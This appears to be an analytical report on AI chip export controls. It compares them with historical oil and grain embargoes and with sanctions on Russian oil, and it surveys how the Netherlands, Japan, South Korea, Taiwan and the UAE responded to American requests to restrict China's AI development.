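Chip controls can't prevent know-how from leaking. Training a system on a rival model's answers, known as distillation, takes a fraction of the compute that the original needed. The Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, and R1 performed about as well. Egan writes that many people believe R1 drew on OpenAI's know-how, through distillation or informal conversations. The original model's owner can block accounts it suspects of distillation. Copying helps a follower stay close behind but doesn't by itself put it in front, and serving the copied model to millions of users still takes a great many chips.

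### How soon China could replace each stage

Huawei is China's leading designer of AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that it made 800,000 of its Ascend chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. Because each chip is much weaker than Nvidia's, the 2026 output amounts to about 880,000 H100 equivalents, less than 4 per cent of Nvidia's 23 million. Other Chinese companies add to the national total, but China is still far behind. By the same measure, all the compute smuggled into China through 2025 would equal about nine months of Huawei's 2026 output.

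Huawei still relies heavily on foreign high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI estimates that of Huawei's 1.5 million chips, about 510,000 use stockpiled or smuggled HBM and only 240,000 use Chinese HBM. The other 750,000 use a slower kind of memory. If Huawei had only Chinese HBM, Nvidia's 2026 output would provide almost 200 times as much computing power as Huawei's, because Nvidia has about 73 times as much usable HBM and its chips provide 2.7 times as much computing power per gigabyte. Epoch AI expects that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable HBM and 9 times as much computing power per gigabyte, for a gap of roughly 100-fold.

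At present, South Korea could do a great deal to limit China's AI chip output by preventing the smuggling of high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Once China made enough memory of its own, the most useful chokepoint would shift to processors, where China's weakness depends on restricted access to Dutch machines and Taiwanese factories.

The table shows how soon China might manage without foreign suppliers. The entries for design software and packaging are rough judgements.

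| Stage | China's position in 2026 | Prospects for replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Design software | Three foreign firms hold over 80% of the Chinese market | Probably years for the most advanced designs |
| EUV lithography | A prototype | Between 2028 and some time after 2030 |
| Fabrication | Half the transistor density of TSMC's process for Nvidia's newest chips | Usable chips now, but still about half TSMC's density in 2030 |
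| High-bandwidth memory | Two generations behind | Much larger volumes by 2028 to 2030 |
| Packaging | Huawei already combines several dies in one chip | Possible now, but larger packages may fail more often |
| Data centres | China builds its own | No foreign supplier needed, apart from the chips |

Estimates of when China could replace restricted technology with its own vary most for lithography. Epoch AI thinks Chinese replacements for the restricted machines are unlikely before 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had built a prototype EUV machine, that the government wanted working chips from it by 2028, and that people close to the project thought 2030 more realistic. The later dates seem safer to assume, because it takes a long time to get from a prototype to a factory full of reliable machines.

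Forecasts for memory differ too. The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) puts the Chinese company CXMT at 9 per cent of the market for DRAM, the ordinary memory from which manufacturers build HBM. The market tracker Counterpoint Research thinks this share could fall as Korean firms begin selling a new generation of HBM. But a Counterpoint analyst quoted in Herald Business' *Micron closes in on SK hynix in DRAM market share* (2026) says CXMT will join the three leading memory makers sooner or later. CXMT also plans a second factory in Beijing.

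Even with generous assumptions about memory, Epoch AI calculates that Huawei would make only 12 to 18 million H100 equivalents in 2030, less than a fifth of what it expects Nvidia to make in 2028. But that would be close to the total for all the AI chips running in the world at the end of 2025, which Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates at about 16 million. So by 2030 China might have far less compute than the United States and still be able to train systems well beyond those of 2025 on its own chips.

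Software is another obstacle. When DeepSeek tried to train a later model on Ascend chips, Huawei sent engineers to help, but they couldn't complete a training run and DeepSeek went back to Nvidia chips. Such problems usually shrink as more developers use a system, and export controls push Chinese developers towards Huawei's.

China's reliance on smuggled chips and old memory stocks suggests that the restrictions have slowed it. Huang argued in December 2025 that they had not, but he had an obvious commercial interest in saying so. ASML's finance chief raised a stronger objection, that controls speed up China's efforts to replace foreign suppliers. But lifting the controls would not necessarily stop those efforts. After Washington allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip, to resume in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of it. China seems willing to give up some compute now to become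 independent later.

### Rare earths and other minerals

China has chokepoints of its own. It refines about 90 per cent of the world's rare earths, a group of 17 metals used in powerful magnets and lasers. Chipmaking machines use rare-earth magnets to move wafers precisely. China also produces nearly all of the world's gallium, which goes into some specialised chips. It began requiring export licences for gallium and germanium in 2023 and for seven rare earths in April 2025. Within about two months of the rare-earth rule, car makers in several countries had stopped some production lines because they lacked magnets.

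China's controls on mineral exports have already won it a concession. In 2025, Washington restricted chip design software, then lifted the restriction weeks later on condition that Beijing speed up approvals for mineral exports, according to TrendForce. In October 2025, China announced a rule much like the American one on foreign products. It would have required licences for certain foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths. China suspended the rule the next month as part of a truce with Washington.

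Other countries have rare-earth deposits, and the methods for refining them are well known, so replacing China mainly takes money, permits and time. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, predicted in late 2025 that China's leverage would last one to two years, but Japan's experience suggests it will last longer. China interrupted Japan's supplies in 2010, and Japan then took about a decade to cut China's share of its rare-earth imports from roughly 90 to 60 per cent.

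China can also use mineral controls to punish the states that Washington asks for help, since Dutch, Japanese and Korean manufacturers all use Chinese materials. In a complete break in trade, though, China would have more to lose in chips. Epoch AI estimates that China's economy is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in chip supplies as the American economy.

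## How restricting chips differs from restricting oil and food

Governments have long tried to withhold oil and grain from each other, usually with disappointing results because the target could buy from someone else. A country cut off from advanced AI chips has far fewer alternative suppliers.

### The Arab oil embargo of 1973–74

In October 1973, after Egypt and Syria attacked Israel, Arab oil producers stopped selling oil to countries they regarded as Israel's supporters, chiefly the United States and the Netherlands. They also agreed to cut their total output by 5 per cent, and by another 5 per cent each month until they got what they wanted, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *The 1973 oil embargo*. The sales ban did only limited harm to the countries it targeted, but the cut in output hurt almost every oil importer.

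American imports of Arab oil fell 98 per cent, from 1.2 million barrels a day to 18,000, but the journalist Anthony Sampson puts the fall in total American oil supplies at only 7.4 per cent. In Rotterdam, the Dutch port that refined oil for much of northern Europe, the Arab rules should have removed 2.3 million of the usual 3.2 million barrels a day. The actual loss was probably between 1.0 and 1.3 million, according to the CIA's *International Oil Developments* (1973), because the oil companies replaced some of the Arab oil with Iranian and Indonesian oil that would otherwise have gone mainly to Japan.

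The table gives the CIA's estimates of oil losses for the first quarter of 1974, as a share of expected consumption.

| Region | If companies had followed the Arab rules and rerouted nothing | With rerouting |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 13% | 13% |
| Western Europe | 18% | 13% |
| Japan | 6% | 19% |
| Other | 6% | 7% |

Japan was not a target of the 1973 oil embargo, but it stood to lose a larger share of its oil than the United States did. The CIA (1973) expected the heaviest losses in Europe to fall on Denmark, Ireland, Sweden, Switzerland and West Germany, which relied on imported petrol and other refined products. The Netherlands, which was a target, could protect itself by exporting less from its own refineries.

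The producers were also divided. Iran and Venezuela never joined. Iraq stopped its small sales to the United States and the Netherlands but ignored the production cuts, because it needed the money and thought the cuts would make enemies for the Arab cause.

Economists dispute how much oil left the market. James Hamilton calculates that Arab output in November was 4.4 million barrels a day below its September level, a shortfall equal to 7.5 per cent of world supply, and that other producers made up little of it. Lutz Kilian objects that Saudi and Kuwaiti output had been unusually high in September. Joel Darmstadter argues in Resources' *Reflections on the Oil Shock of 40 Years Ago* that OPEC's output hardly changed and that the embargo was largely symbolic. The CIA's estimates from the time support Hamilton's view that there was a real cut, though Kilian may be right that it was smaller than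 it looks. Nobody disputes that the Gulf producers doubled the price on 1 January 1974. They lifted the embargo in March without having achieved its stated political aims.

An Arab embargo in 1967 had failed more completely. According to Brookings' *The 1967 war and the oil weapon*, it removed at most 1.5 million barrels a day, while the United States raised its output by about a million and Venezuela and Iran supplied the rest. American output peaked in 1972, so by the second embargo the United States no longer had the spare capacity that other sellers need to defeat a restriction.

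### The grain embargo of 1980–81

President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union on 4 January 1980, after it invaded Afghanistan, and President Reagan lifted the restriction in April 1981 (Coppess, Paulson and Schnitkey, *U.S. Corn, Soybean, Wheat Exports and USSR Grain Embargo*, 2018). The restriction withheld 17 million tons of wheat and maize that Soviet buyers had expected to receive by the end of September 1980, but left in place 8 million tons guaranteed by an earlier agreement. The CIA's *USSR* (1981) compares each seller's likely deliveries that year with its actual deliveries.

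| Seller | Expected before the embargo (million tons) | Delivered (million tons) |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 25.9 | 8.4 |
| Argentina | 3.0 | 6.0 |
| Australia | 3.0 | 4.4 |
| Canada | 2.4 | 4.3 |
| European Community | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| Eastern Europe | 0.9 | 1.8 |
| Total, with smaller sellers | 36.0 | 27.6 |

Australia, Canada and the European Community had all promised not to replace the American grain, but together they sold 4.3 million tons more than expected. They had agreed only to keep to "traditional or historic levels", which in practice came to mean as much as they had ever sold or more. Argentina, which usually gets the blame for undermining the embargo, sold twice as much as expected, but its extra sales were smaller, at 3 million tons.

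The other exporters' half-hearted cooperation may still have made the grain embargo more effective. American analysts had predicted that the Soviet Union would replace 12 to 15 million tons if those exporters ignored the embargo, and 6 to 9 million if they cooperated. The CIA put the actual amount at about 8.6 million. The Christian Science Monitor's *The grain embargo did pinch the Russians* reports 15 million, a figure that opponents of the embargo used and that includes grain Moscow saved by exporting less to its allies. The CIA's figure seems the better guide to what other exporters did because it is based on a count of their deliveries.

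Shipping also limited Soviet grain imports. Argentina's ports are shallow, so moving the same amount of grain took about twice as many ships as from American ports, and Soviet harbours became congested. Soviet meat production fell by 3 per cent in 1980, partly because of a bad harvest. By early 1981 the CIA expected grain imports to recover to 34 million tons in the second year, with port capacity a bigger obstacle than finding sellers. By then, the United States had annoyed its partners by signing a grain agreement with China, which Canada and Australia considered a breach of its promise to stay out of their usual markets. It had also spent about $2.2 billion compensating for the disrupted sales, according to Agri-Pulse's *Trump tariff war fallout recalls Soviet grain embargo aftermath*.

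### Sanctions on Russian oil

Restrictions on Russian oil target the seller, so they fail if enough other buyers step in. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western countries stopped buying most of its oil, and India and China bought it at a discount. According to Mint's *Russian oil discount for Indian refiners jumps to $8 a barrel*, the discount reached about $30 a barrel in 2022, was down to between $2 and $4 in October 2025, and rose again to as much as $8 after Washington imposed sanctions on Rosneft and Lukoil, the two largest Russian producers. The sanctions cost Russia money but didn't stop its exports. Dinakar (2026), in *Russian oil sanctions look porous as India, China absorb excess supply*, calculates that Russia was shipping about 2.9 million barrels a day in December 2025, although unsanctioned producers could have supplied only 1 to 1.5 million.

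Washington then loosened its own restriction. A war in the Middle East began on 28 February 2026 and nearly closed the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf. On 12 March the US Treasury let buyers take delivery of Russian oil already at sea (Cleary Trade Watch, *OFAC Issues Temporary Reprieve for Certain Russian Origin Crude Oil Shipments*, 2026). It renewed the permission until June. Russian crude exports rose from 4.9 million barrels a day in February to 6 million in May, according to The National's *Russia's oil windfall outlasts the US's wartime waiver* (2026). India's foreign minister, S. Jaishankar, complained that Washington had urged India to buy Russian oil in 2022 to steady the market and later punished it for doing so.

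India kept buying Russian oil after the permission lapsed. Business Standard's *Russian crude discounts, high freight stall India's return to West Asia oil* (2026) reports that it took 2.8 million barrels a day in the week beginning 29 June, more than half its imports, arguing that Russian oil "is not sanctioned". Wickenden's *October 2026 — Monthly analysis of Russian fossil fuel exports and sanctions* (2026) finds that Russia earned €754 million a day from fossil fuels in October, the most since December 2022, and that tankers under sanctions carried 60 per cent of its seaborne oil. Some of this reflects higher prices more than failing sanctions, since revenue rose 14 per cent in a month while volumes barely changed.

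Buyers can also switch away from Russian oil quickly. Indian refiners ordered less Russian crude for November because Chinese demand had pushed up its price and Middle Eastern oil was available again, according to Bloomberg's *India Shuns Costly Russian Oil as Middle East Flows Recover* (2026). Switching isn't always so easy. When Washington briefly allowed sales of Iranian oil in March 2026, India managed to buy only two cargoes, and it bought none when Washington allowed them again in the summer. Its refiners had not dealt with Iran's state oil company for seven years and no longer had contacts there.

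### Substitutes and essential stages

Oil from one country can replace oil from another, so a restriction works only if nearly every large seller supports it. Chipmaking requires every stage of production, so a state that alone controls one stage can stop production for the target by closing it, even if the states that control the other stages don't cooperate.

Suppose four states could each withhold something from a target, and each does so with probability p, independently of the others. If they all sell the same good, the embargo holds only if all four take part, which happens with probability p⁴. If each controls a different essential stage of production, any one of them can block the target alone, so the probability of an effective embargo is 1 − (1 − p)⁴.

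| Chance that each state withholds | All four substitute suppliers withhold | At least one of four essential stages closes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.76 |
| 0.5 | 0.06 | 0.94 |
| 0.7 | 0.24 | 0.99 |
| 0.9 | 0.66 | More than 0.99 |

Suppose a state asks four suppliers to withhold a good, and each decides independently. If the suppliers can substitute for one another, as with oil or food, all four must withhold, so each would need to be about 97 per cent likely to do so for the request to have a 90 per cent chance of success. If each supplier instead controls an essential stage of production, as with chips, only one needs to withhold, and a likelihood of about 44 per cent for each would give the same chance of success.

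The example exaggerates the contrast a little. An incomplete embargo can still hurt, and the Soviet Union imported 8.4 million tons less grain than it had planned. Some stages of chip production also have suppliers in more than one country. Closing off advanced memory, for instance, takes both South Korea and the United States. If two of the four stages each required two states to withhold supply, the chance of closing at least one stage would fall from 0.99 to 0.98. Some supply may also get through a closed stage, and a target with plenty of chips already installed can carry on for some time.

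Oil is not always easy to replace either. In 1941 the United States supplied about four-fifths of Japan's oil. When the United States, Britain and the Dutch East Indies stopped selling to Japan that summer, it had nowhere else to buy enough. Japan attacked Pearl Harbor four months later and then seized the Dutch oilfields. An embargo on an ordinary commodity can therefore cut off a country's supply if a few friendly states control most of it, but this one did not stop Japan's expansion.

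Other suppliers also have different incentives when the restricted stage of production is essential. When the United States withheld grain, Argentina could sell more at a better price. If the Netherlands withheld chipmaking machines, the makers of other factory equipment would probably sell less to China, because a new chip factory needs both. They would have good reason to lobby the Dutch government to lift the restriction, but they could not profit by supplying the missing machines themselves.

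Chip restrictions also do less harm to bystanders. Taking Russian oil off the market raises the price for everyone, including the countries imposing the sanctions, which is why Washington relented in March 2026. A seller that withholds chips from China loses that market but doesn't create a shortage elsewhere, because the chips can go to other customers, who are mostly short of them.

### When the four decisions are linked

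Governments don't decide independently, because the same American officials lobby them all, the same Chinese threats worry them all, and each watches what the others do. Suppose relations with Washington are good half the time, when each state withholds with probability 0.95, and bad the other half, when the probability is 0.45. The average is still 0.7, but the chance that all four substitute suppliers take part rises from 0.24 to 0.43, and the chance that at least one essential stage closes falls from 0.99 to 0.95. If the four states always made the same choice, both chances would be 0.7 and the advantage of essential stages would disappear.

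Free-riding can further reduce the chance that any state closes a stage. If one closure is enough, each state would prefer that another state act and suffer the retaliation. Game theorists call this the volunteer's dilemma. Suppose a closure is worth 20 to each of four states, and the state that makes it loses 10 to retaliation. In the equilibrium where all four behave alike, each must be equally well off whether it acts or waits. That happens when each acts with a probability of about 0.21, which makes the chance that at least one acts 0.60. With two states, that chance would be 0.75, so adding chokepoints in other countries can make action less likely.

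The states can agree on who acts and share the cost, and the requesting state can pay the state whose stage of the supply chain is hardest to replace. If the requesting state controls an essential stage, it can close that stage itself. The United States can already do this with its own chips and design software, and through its rules on foreign-made products. Even so, the figure of 0.99 describes what the supply chain makes possible and shouldn't be read as a forecast.

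### What the same structure means for buyers

A country that wants to keep buying chips needs every stage of the supply chain to stay open to it. If each of four stages has a 95 per cent chance of staying open in a given year, the chance that all four do is about 81 per cent. A buyer of oil with four possible sellers, each equally reliable and able to meet its whole demand, would lose all of them about once in 160,000 years if those losses were independent. In practice they aren't, and the closure of the Strait of Hormuz cut off several exporters at once. The oil buyer's risk is still far lower.

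If a chip buyer moved one of the four stages home and made it perfectly reliable, the chance of keeping all four open would rise only from 0.81 to 0.86. Späth (2026), in *The Great AI Game*, reaches a similar conclusion without calculating probabilities. Importers can buy oil from several markets, but several layers of AI have only one or two suppliers. He therefore considers control of every layer implausible for virtually any state, and thinks countries outside the United States and China can choose only what kind of dependence to accept.

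The states that Washington asks for help in restricting chips also buy them. The Netherlands makes lithography machines but relies on other countries to design and manufacture the chips its companies use. A state that helps build a system for cutting China off also has to consider how it would fare if another state used that system against it.

### Oil, grain and chips compared

The entries below are rough judgements, since conditions vary by country and year.

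| | Oil | Grain | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of suppliers | Dozens of exporting countries | A handful of large exporters and many small ones | One to three firms at several stages |
| Interchangeability | High, though refineries suit particular grades | High | Low, because no stage replaces another |
| Storage | Months of reserves | Months, sometimes more than a year | Chips store well, but their output can't be saved for new tasks |
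| Durability | A single use | A single use | Several years of use |
| Speed of harm | Weeks to months | Months | Months to years for owners of chips, immediate for users of foreign AI services |
| Replacement time | Weeks to months, given spare capacity | Weeks to a harvest | Years, possibly more than ten for the hardest machines |
| Ease of tracing | Hard after blending or refining | Hard after transshipment | Easier for large data centres than for single chips |
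| Humanitarian objections | Moderate | Strong | Weak so far |

Stored oil gives importers time to react. In March 2026, members of the International Energy Agency (IEA), which coordinates the emergency reserves of many oil-importing countries, held more than 1.2 billion barrels, and companies held another 600 million on government orders (IEA, 2026). Together, these stocks equalled about 90 days of the oil that passed through the Strait of Hormuz before the war, roughly 20 million barrels a day. By 15 March, members had committed to releasing about 412 million barrels in response to what the IEA (2026) called the largest supply disruption in the history of the oil market.

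Leicht points out in *Datacenter Delusions* that a government can store petroleum or gas but not the answers its citizens will want from an AI system next month. A country that relies on foreign data centres could lose its AI service within minutes. A ban on new chips would have little effect at first on a country that owns the chips it uses. Restricting services therefore does harm much faster than restricting chips, and a government trying to slow a rival's long-term progress might choose to restrict chips for that reason.

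Oil has always been hard to trace. In 1973 Aramco, the American-owned company that produced Saudi Arabia's oil, had to certify that every barrel reached its intended destination, though a secret exception allowed supplies to the US Navy, according to Medina Publishing's *John Kemp of Reuters recalls the oil embargo of ’73* (2014). Saudi Arabia wanted Arab inspectors in Rotterdam to check where oil went from there, but the Dutch refused to admit them. Refining makes oil even harder to trace. Wickenden counts twelve shipments to European Union ports in October 2026 from refineries that process Russian crude, despite a ban on products made from it.

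An AI chip remains individually identifiable, and a data centre with a hundred thousand of them is hard to hide. But small numbers of chips are easy to move. At the $82 a barrel that Russian crude averaged in May 2026, oil worth as much as one $30,000 chip would weigh about 50 tonnes. Tracing alone also doesn't stop shipments. Russian oil still reaches buyers even though analysts can identify most of the tankers carrying it.

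### Why food is harder to withhold

Restricting food can starve people who had no part in the dispute. A 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions forbids starving civilians as a method of warfare, but it does not require a country at peace to sell grain. In a non-binding opinion in 1999, the United Nations Committee on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights said that states should always refrain from embargoes that endanger other countries' access to food. Since 2000, American law has generally required the president to get Congress's approval before including food or medicine in new unilateral sanctions.

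The grain embargo largely avoided the problem because Washington aimed it at animal feed. The Soviet Union had less meat than planned and paid more for its imports, but nobody went hungry. An embargo that threatened the bread supply would have put more pressure on Moscow but been much harder to defend, so a democratic government may be unable to sustain a restriction that hurts enough to work.

People need oil for heating, farming and transport, so this objection also applies to oil, though less strongly. Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, justified the American waivers on Russian oil partly as help for countries vulnerable to energy shortages.

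Restricting chips seldom raises the humanitarian concerns that restricting oil or food does, because a country without the newest chips can still feed and treat its people. That may change as hospitals and public services come to rely on AI. The state seeking the restrictions could then exempt medical uses by offering access to models that run in its own data centres, although the target would have to trust it not to cut off that access.

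### Is compute the new oil?

Officials and companies often compare compute with oil. When the United States launched Pax Silica, the American official Jacob Helberg said that oil and steel powered the twentieth century and that compute and minerals would power this one. The comparison fits best on the question of who controls the technology and on what terms.

*The Commodification of AI Sovereignty* (Yew, Creasey et al., 2026) compares the companies that now sell "sovereign AI" to governments with American and British oil companies in the twentieth-century Middle East. Those oil companies held concessions, contracts that gave them exclusive rights to land and its oil. Aramco described its business as a partnership that would modernise Saudi Arabia, and Nvidia now describes its work with governments in similar terms. In Iran, the Anglo-Persian Oil Company calculated the government's royalties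 with formulas so technical that they helped it contain disputes over who should control the oil.

Yew and colleagues' comparison with oil is most useful on the subject of skills. Oil companies trained local people mainly to operate particular machines, and kept most of the engineering and research elsewhere. When producing countries later took ownership of their oil, many still needed foreign experts to run the industry. Yew and colleagues see a similar risk when Nvidia trains developers to use its own tools, some of which need a licence priced by the number of chips. They suggest measuring how much a project teaches people to build AI systems without depending on any one supplier. Cloud companies can also cut off a customer's service at any time, a power oil companies did not have over a barrel they had already delivered.

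Yew and colleagues acknowledge that the analogy has limits. Oil companies came to a country for a resource it already had, whereas AI companies arrive offering one. A country can build AI systems almost anywhere, but it can produce oil only where there are deposits. This matters a good deal for bargaining, because Saudi Arabia could take over Aramco and keep the oilfields, while a government that seized a data centre would own ageing chips and have trouble buying the next generation.

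Leicht asked in 2025 whether any country could become an "AI oil state" that gained influence by renting out compute. He estimated that a major oil power in the 2010s controlled about 5 per cent of world production, and that the United Arab Emirates might, at best, reach 5 to 10 per cent of the world's compute. The European Union's planned large data centres and France's projects would together reach perhaps 2 per cent. An AI oil state could cut supply to raise prices, or rescue a large economy that had fallen behind. In a serious crisis, it could seize the chips it hosts and change sides.

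A state that relies on imported chips has to keep buying them from its supplier to maintain its share of the world's compute. An oil exporter that stops expanding can hold its market share for years, but at recent growth rates, a state with 5 per cent of the world's compute that bought no more chips would fall to about 2 per cent within a year. Leicht thinks the lasting advantage lies in cheap energy and the ability to get data centres running quickly. On that view, the Emirates is more like a good refinery site than an oilfield, because it offers a place to run chips that another country supplies.

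Oil supply also has chokepoints, which the usual contrast with chips overlooks. Before the 1973 embargo, Belgium and Luxembourg got about 60 per cent of their oil through the Netherlands, so disruption in Rotterdam affected them no matter how many countries had oil to sell. In 2026 the Strait of Hormuz was a chokepoint for several exporters at once. But traders can often find another route or refinery within months, while nobody has yet found another source of the most advanced lithography machines.

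### Models that anyone can download

The contrast between chips and oil or food does not hold for AI models that anyone can download. Copying such a model costs almost nothing, and one good model can do much the same work as another, so one developer can replace another as a supplier. A restriction on these models therefore works only if every capable developer takes part, as a grain embargo works only if every large exporter does.

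The release of an AI model is also harder to repair than a breach of a grain embargo. An exporter that breaks the embargo can rejoin it and keep next year's grain at home, but a model that thousands of people have downloaded stays available for good. Suppose four developers could each release a dangerous model, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of holding back in any given year. The chance that none of them has released one after three years is only 54 per cent.

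Späth describes a "rubber-band" pattern in which open models repeatedly catch up with the best closed ones within months. He considers this the main reason that countries without frontier developers can still use advanced AI. He expects the pattern to last only if imitators keep finding ways to copy what the leading companies try to protect. While it lasts, a chip restriction can't keep its target from getting frontier capabilities from months earlier. Downloaded models also make buyers less dependent on suppliers, who can't take back a copy that runs on the buyer's own machines.

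Running the models still takes chips. Späth cites an estimate that running models accounted for about a quarter of demand for data-centre capacity in 2025, and a forecast that it will overtake training by 2030. A country with few chips could download an excellent model and still struggle to run large teams of AI agents or train a better model. Restricting chips offers little protection once a model is public if a single copy is dangerous, for example because it helps someone design a biological weapon. But other states can still use the chip supply chain to slow down a state that is running AI on a huge scale or trying to be the first to build a superintelligence.

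## How governments have answered requests to restrain China's AI

Since 2018 the United States has asked several governments to use their place in the chip supply chain against China. Most have agreed to part of what it asked, usually after months of negotiation and without naming China as the target. The United Arab Emirates has probably gained the most in return. Kazakhstan, which makes no advanced chips, joined the American coalition on AI in June 2026 and the Chinese one three weeks later, and still belonged to both in late November.

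### The Netherlands

In 2018 the Dutch government licensed ASML to sell an EUV machine, the kind that prints the densest chips, to a Chinese customer. The Trump administration wanted to stop the sale, but the machine contained too little American technology for American export rules to apply. Reuters reported in 2020 that Mike Pompeo, then secretary of state, had lobbied the Dutch, and that White House officials had given the prime minister, Mark Rutte, a classified intelligence report when he visited in July 2019. According to the Wall Street Journal, an American official also reminded the Dutch that ASML's machines needed American parts, which Washington could withhold. The Dutch government let the licence lapse, and ASML never delivered the machine. The government gave no public reason because it would not discuss an individual licence.

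The second request covered far more trade. In October 2022 the United States barred American companies from selling advanced chipmaking equipment to China, then pressed the Netherlands and Japan to do the same. The three governments reached an understanding in January 2023. In March Liesje Schreinemacher, the Dutch trade minister, announced that ASML would need licences to export its more advanced DUV machines, and the rule took effect in September. She wrote to parliament that the rule would keep Dutch goods out of foreign weapons programmes, avoid unwanted long-term dependencies and preserve Dutch technological leadership, but she did not name China or ASML in the letter. Chinese chipmakers stocked up on the machines they could still buy, and China's share of ASML's machine sales reached 49 per cent in early 2024.

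In October 2023 the United States extended its own export rules to sales of two older ASML models to advanced Chinese factories, without waiting for the Netherlands to tighten its controls. In September 2024 the Netherlands introduced a licence requirement for the same two models. Reinette Klever, the Dutch trade minister, said that advances in technology had increased the security risks. ASML expected no financial effect, since it already needed American permission for many of these sales. The main change was that ASML now applied to the Dutch government for licences instead of the American government.

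The Dutch have most firmly resisted the MATCH Act, a bill before Congress that would press allies to match American controls. Their prime minister still opposed it in early December 2026. The Netherlands has accepted limits on new machines several times since 2019, but this bill would take the decision away from the Dutch government.

### Japan and South Korea

Japan answered the 2022 request by requiring licenses to export 23 types of chipmaking equipment to most of the world. The rules took effect in July 2023. Yasutoshi Nishimura, the industry minister, said that Japan had no particular country in mind and was meeting its responsibility for international peace as a technological nation. Japanese toolmakers stood to lose sales in China, though their American competitors had already lost sales there.

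Japan was reluctant when Washington sought tighter limits in 2024. An opinion article from that spring in TRT World, the Turkish state broadcaster's English-language outlet, quotes Japan's industry minister as saying there were "no plans to take new measures at this time". The article attributes Dutch and Japanese reluctance partly to the disappointing results of existing limits. Huawei had just released a phone with an advanced processor made in China, sooner than American officials had expected.

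Washington later rewarded Japan and the Netherlands for the controls they had already adopted. In December 2024 it brought more foreign-made chipmaking equipment under its own rules but exempted countries with comparable controls, including those two. South Korea and Taiwan got no exemption. The exemption let a government keep deciding its own companies' licences, which Washington might otherwise decide. This reward was modest and depended on Washington keeping the exemption, which the MATCH Act would make less certain.

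South Korea's position was more awkward because Samsung and SK hynix had large memory factories in China that needed American equipment. Washington exempted the factories from its export controls for a year in October 2022 and indefinitely in 2023. It cancelled the indefinite exemption in August 2025, then approved a year's supply of equipment for 2026, which gives it a chance to ask for something at each renewal.

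In April 2023 the Financial Times reported that the White House had asked South Korea to discourage its memory makers from taking over Micron's sales in China if Beijing banned the American company. Beijing barred Micron from important Chinese infrastructure the next month. A South Korean vice-minister said the companies would decide for themselves, which avoided a quarrel with either great power but left the companies free to sell.

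Washington then asked South Korea to adopt equipment controls like the Dutch and Japanese ones. TRT World describes Seoul as reluctant in spring 2024 because chip exports were booming and its smaller toolmakers relied on China. In December 2024, the United States restricted high-bandwidth memory and applied the rule to Korean chips without Seoul's agreement. South Korea's trade ministry said it expected little effect on Korean companies, which sold most of this memory outside China. Seoul had reason to fear Chinese retaliation. When it agreed to host an American missile-defence system in 2016, China restricted group tourism to South Korea and closed many of the Chinese shops of Lotte, the Korean company that had provided the land.

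### Taiwan

In Taiwan, the most important answers came from a company, TSMC. In 2020 it decided to stop supplying Huawei after Washington changed its export rules. In November 2024 the Commerce Department ordered TSMC to stop making certain advanced AI chips for Chinese customers, after an analysis firm found a TSMC-made component in a Huawei processor. TSMC complied within days.

The government's own main step came in June 2025, when it added Huawei and the Chinese chipmaker SMIC to its list of organisations that Taiwanese companies need a licence to supply, citing weapons proliferation and national security. TSMC had stopped making chips for Huawei almost five years earlier, so the listing did more to restrict help from other Taiwanese companies, such as those that build and equip factories.

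Taiwan has the most obvious reason to fear Chinese AI, since Beijing claims the island and has not ruled out taking it by force. It also relies on the United States for weapons. Fear of China, reliance on the United States and American legal power over TSMC all gave Taiwan reason to comply, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

### The United Arab Emirates

American officials spent much of 2023 warning the Emirates about G42, an Abu Dhabi AI company with close ties to the ruling family and to Chinese suppliers. In October they tightened the licensing rules for sending advanced AI chips to the Gulf. In December G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, told the Financial Times that the company was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work closely with both the United States and China. By February 2024, G42's investment fund had sold its Chinese holdings.

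Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, under terms the companies had worked out with both governments. The larger reward came in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and announced an AI campus with a planned five gigawatts of power, the largest outside the United States. Reuters reported that the preliminary deal allowed up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth of them for G42 and the rest for American companies. The Emirates promised to pay for equally powerful data centres in the United States. In November 2025, almost two years after Peng's announcement, the Commerce Department approved chips for G42 equivalent to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 processors.

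The delay shows why a promised reward is worth less than an immediate one. G42 sold its Chinese holdings under one American president and received most of its reward from another, who could have set new conditions. G42 also changed suppliers, but the country as a whole did not. The Emirati telecoms company e&, for example, has worked with both Microsoft and Huawei.

In 2023, the US government was unsure whether to trust the UAE with chips. In June 2026, G42 joined the Emirati delegation to an American-led summit on AI supply chains. The UAE Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *UAE and US Deepen AI and Technology Partnership at Pax Silica Summit* (2026) presents the country as a trusted partner in AI.

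### Two coalitions

The United States has tried to turn these separate bargains into a coalition. Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore and Israel signed the founding declaration of Pax Silica with it in December 2025, and the United Arab Emirates joined in January 2026. Ten more countries signed in June 2026, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026). Taiwan's status in the coalition is unusual because few governments recognise it as a state. The Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* describes a separate arrangement through which Taiwan endorsed the coalition's principles, while other accounts call it an observer.

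Partners have joined Pax Silica for different reasons. The European Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026), for example, presents signing as a contribution to the European Union's own technological sovereignty. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean finds few tangible results so far, though he mentions a training programme with Stanford University, a pilot project to modernise ports and customs in Panama, and a proposed investment fund involving SoftBank, Temasek and the Emirati state investor Mubadala. He supports the coalition but warns that it will suffer if partners see no clear benefits.

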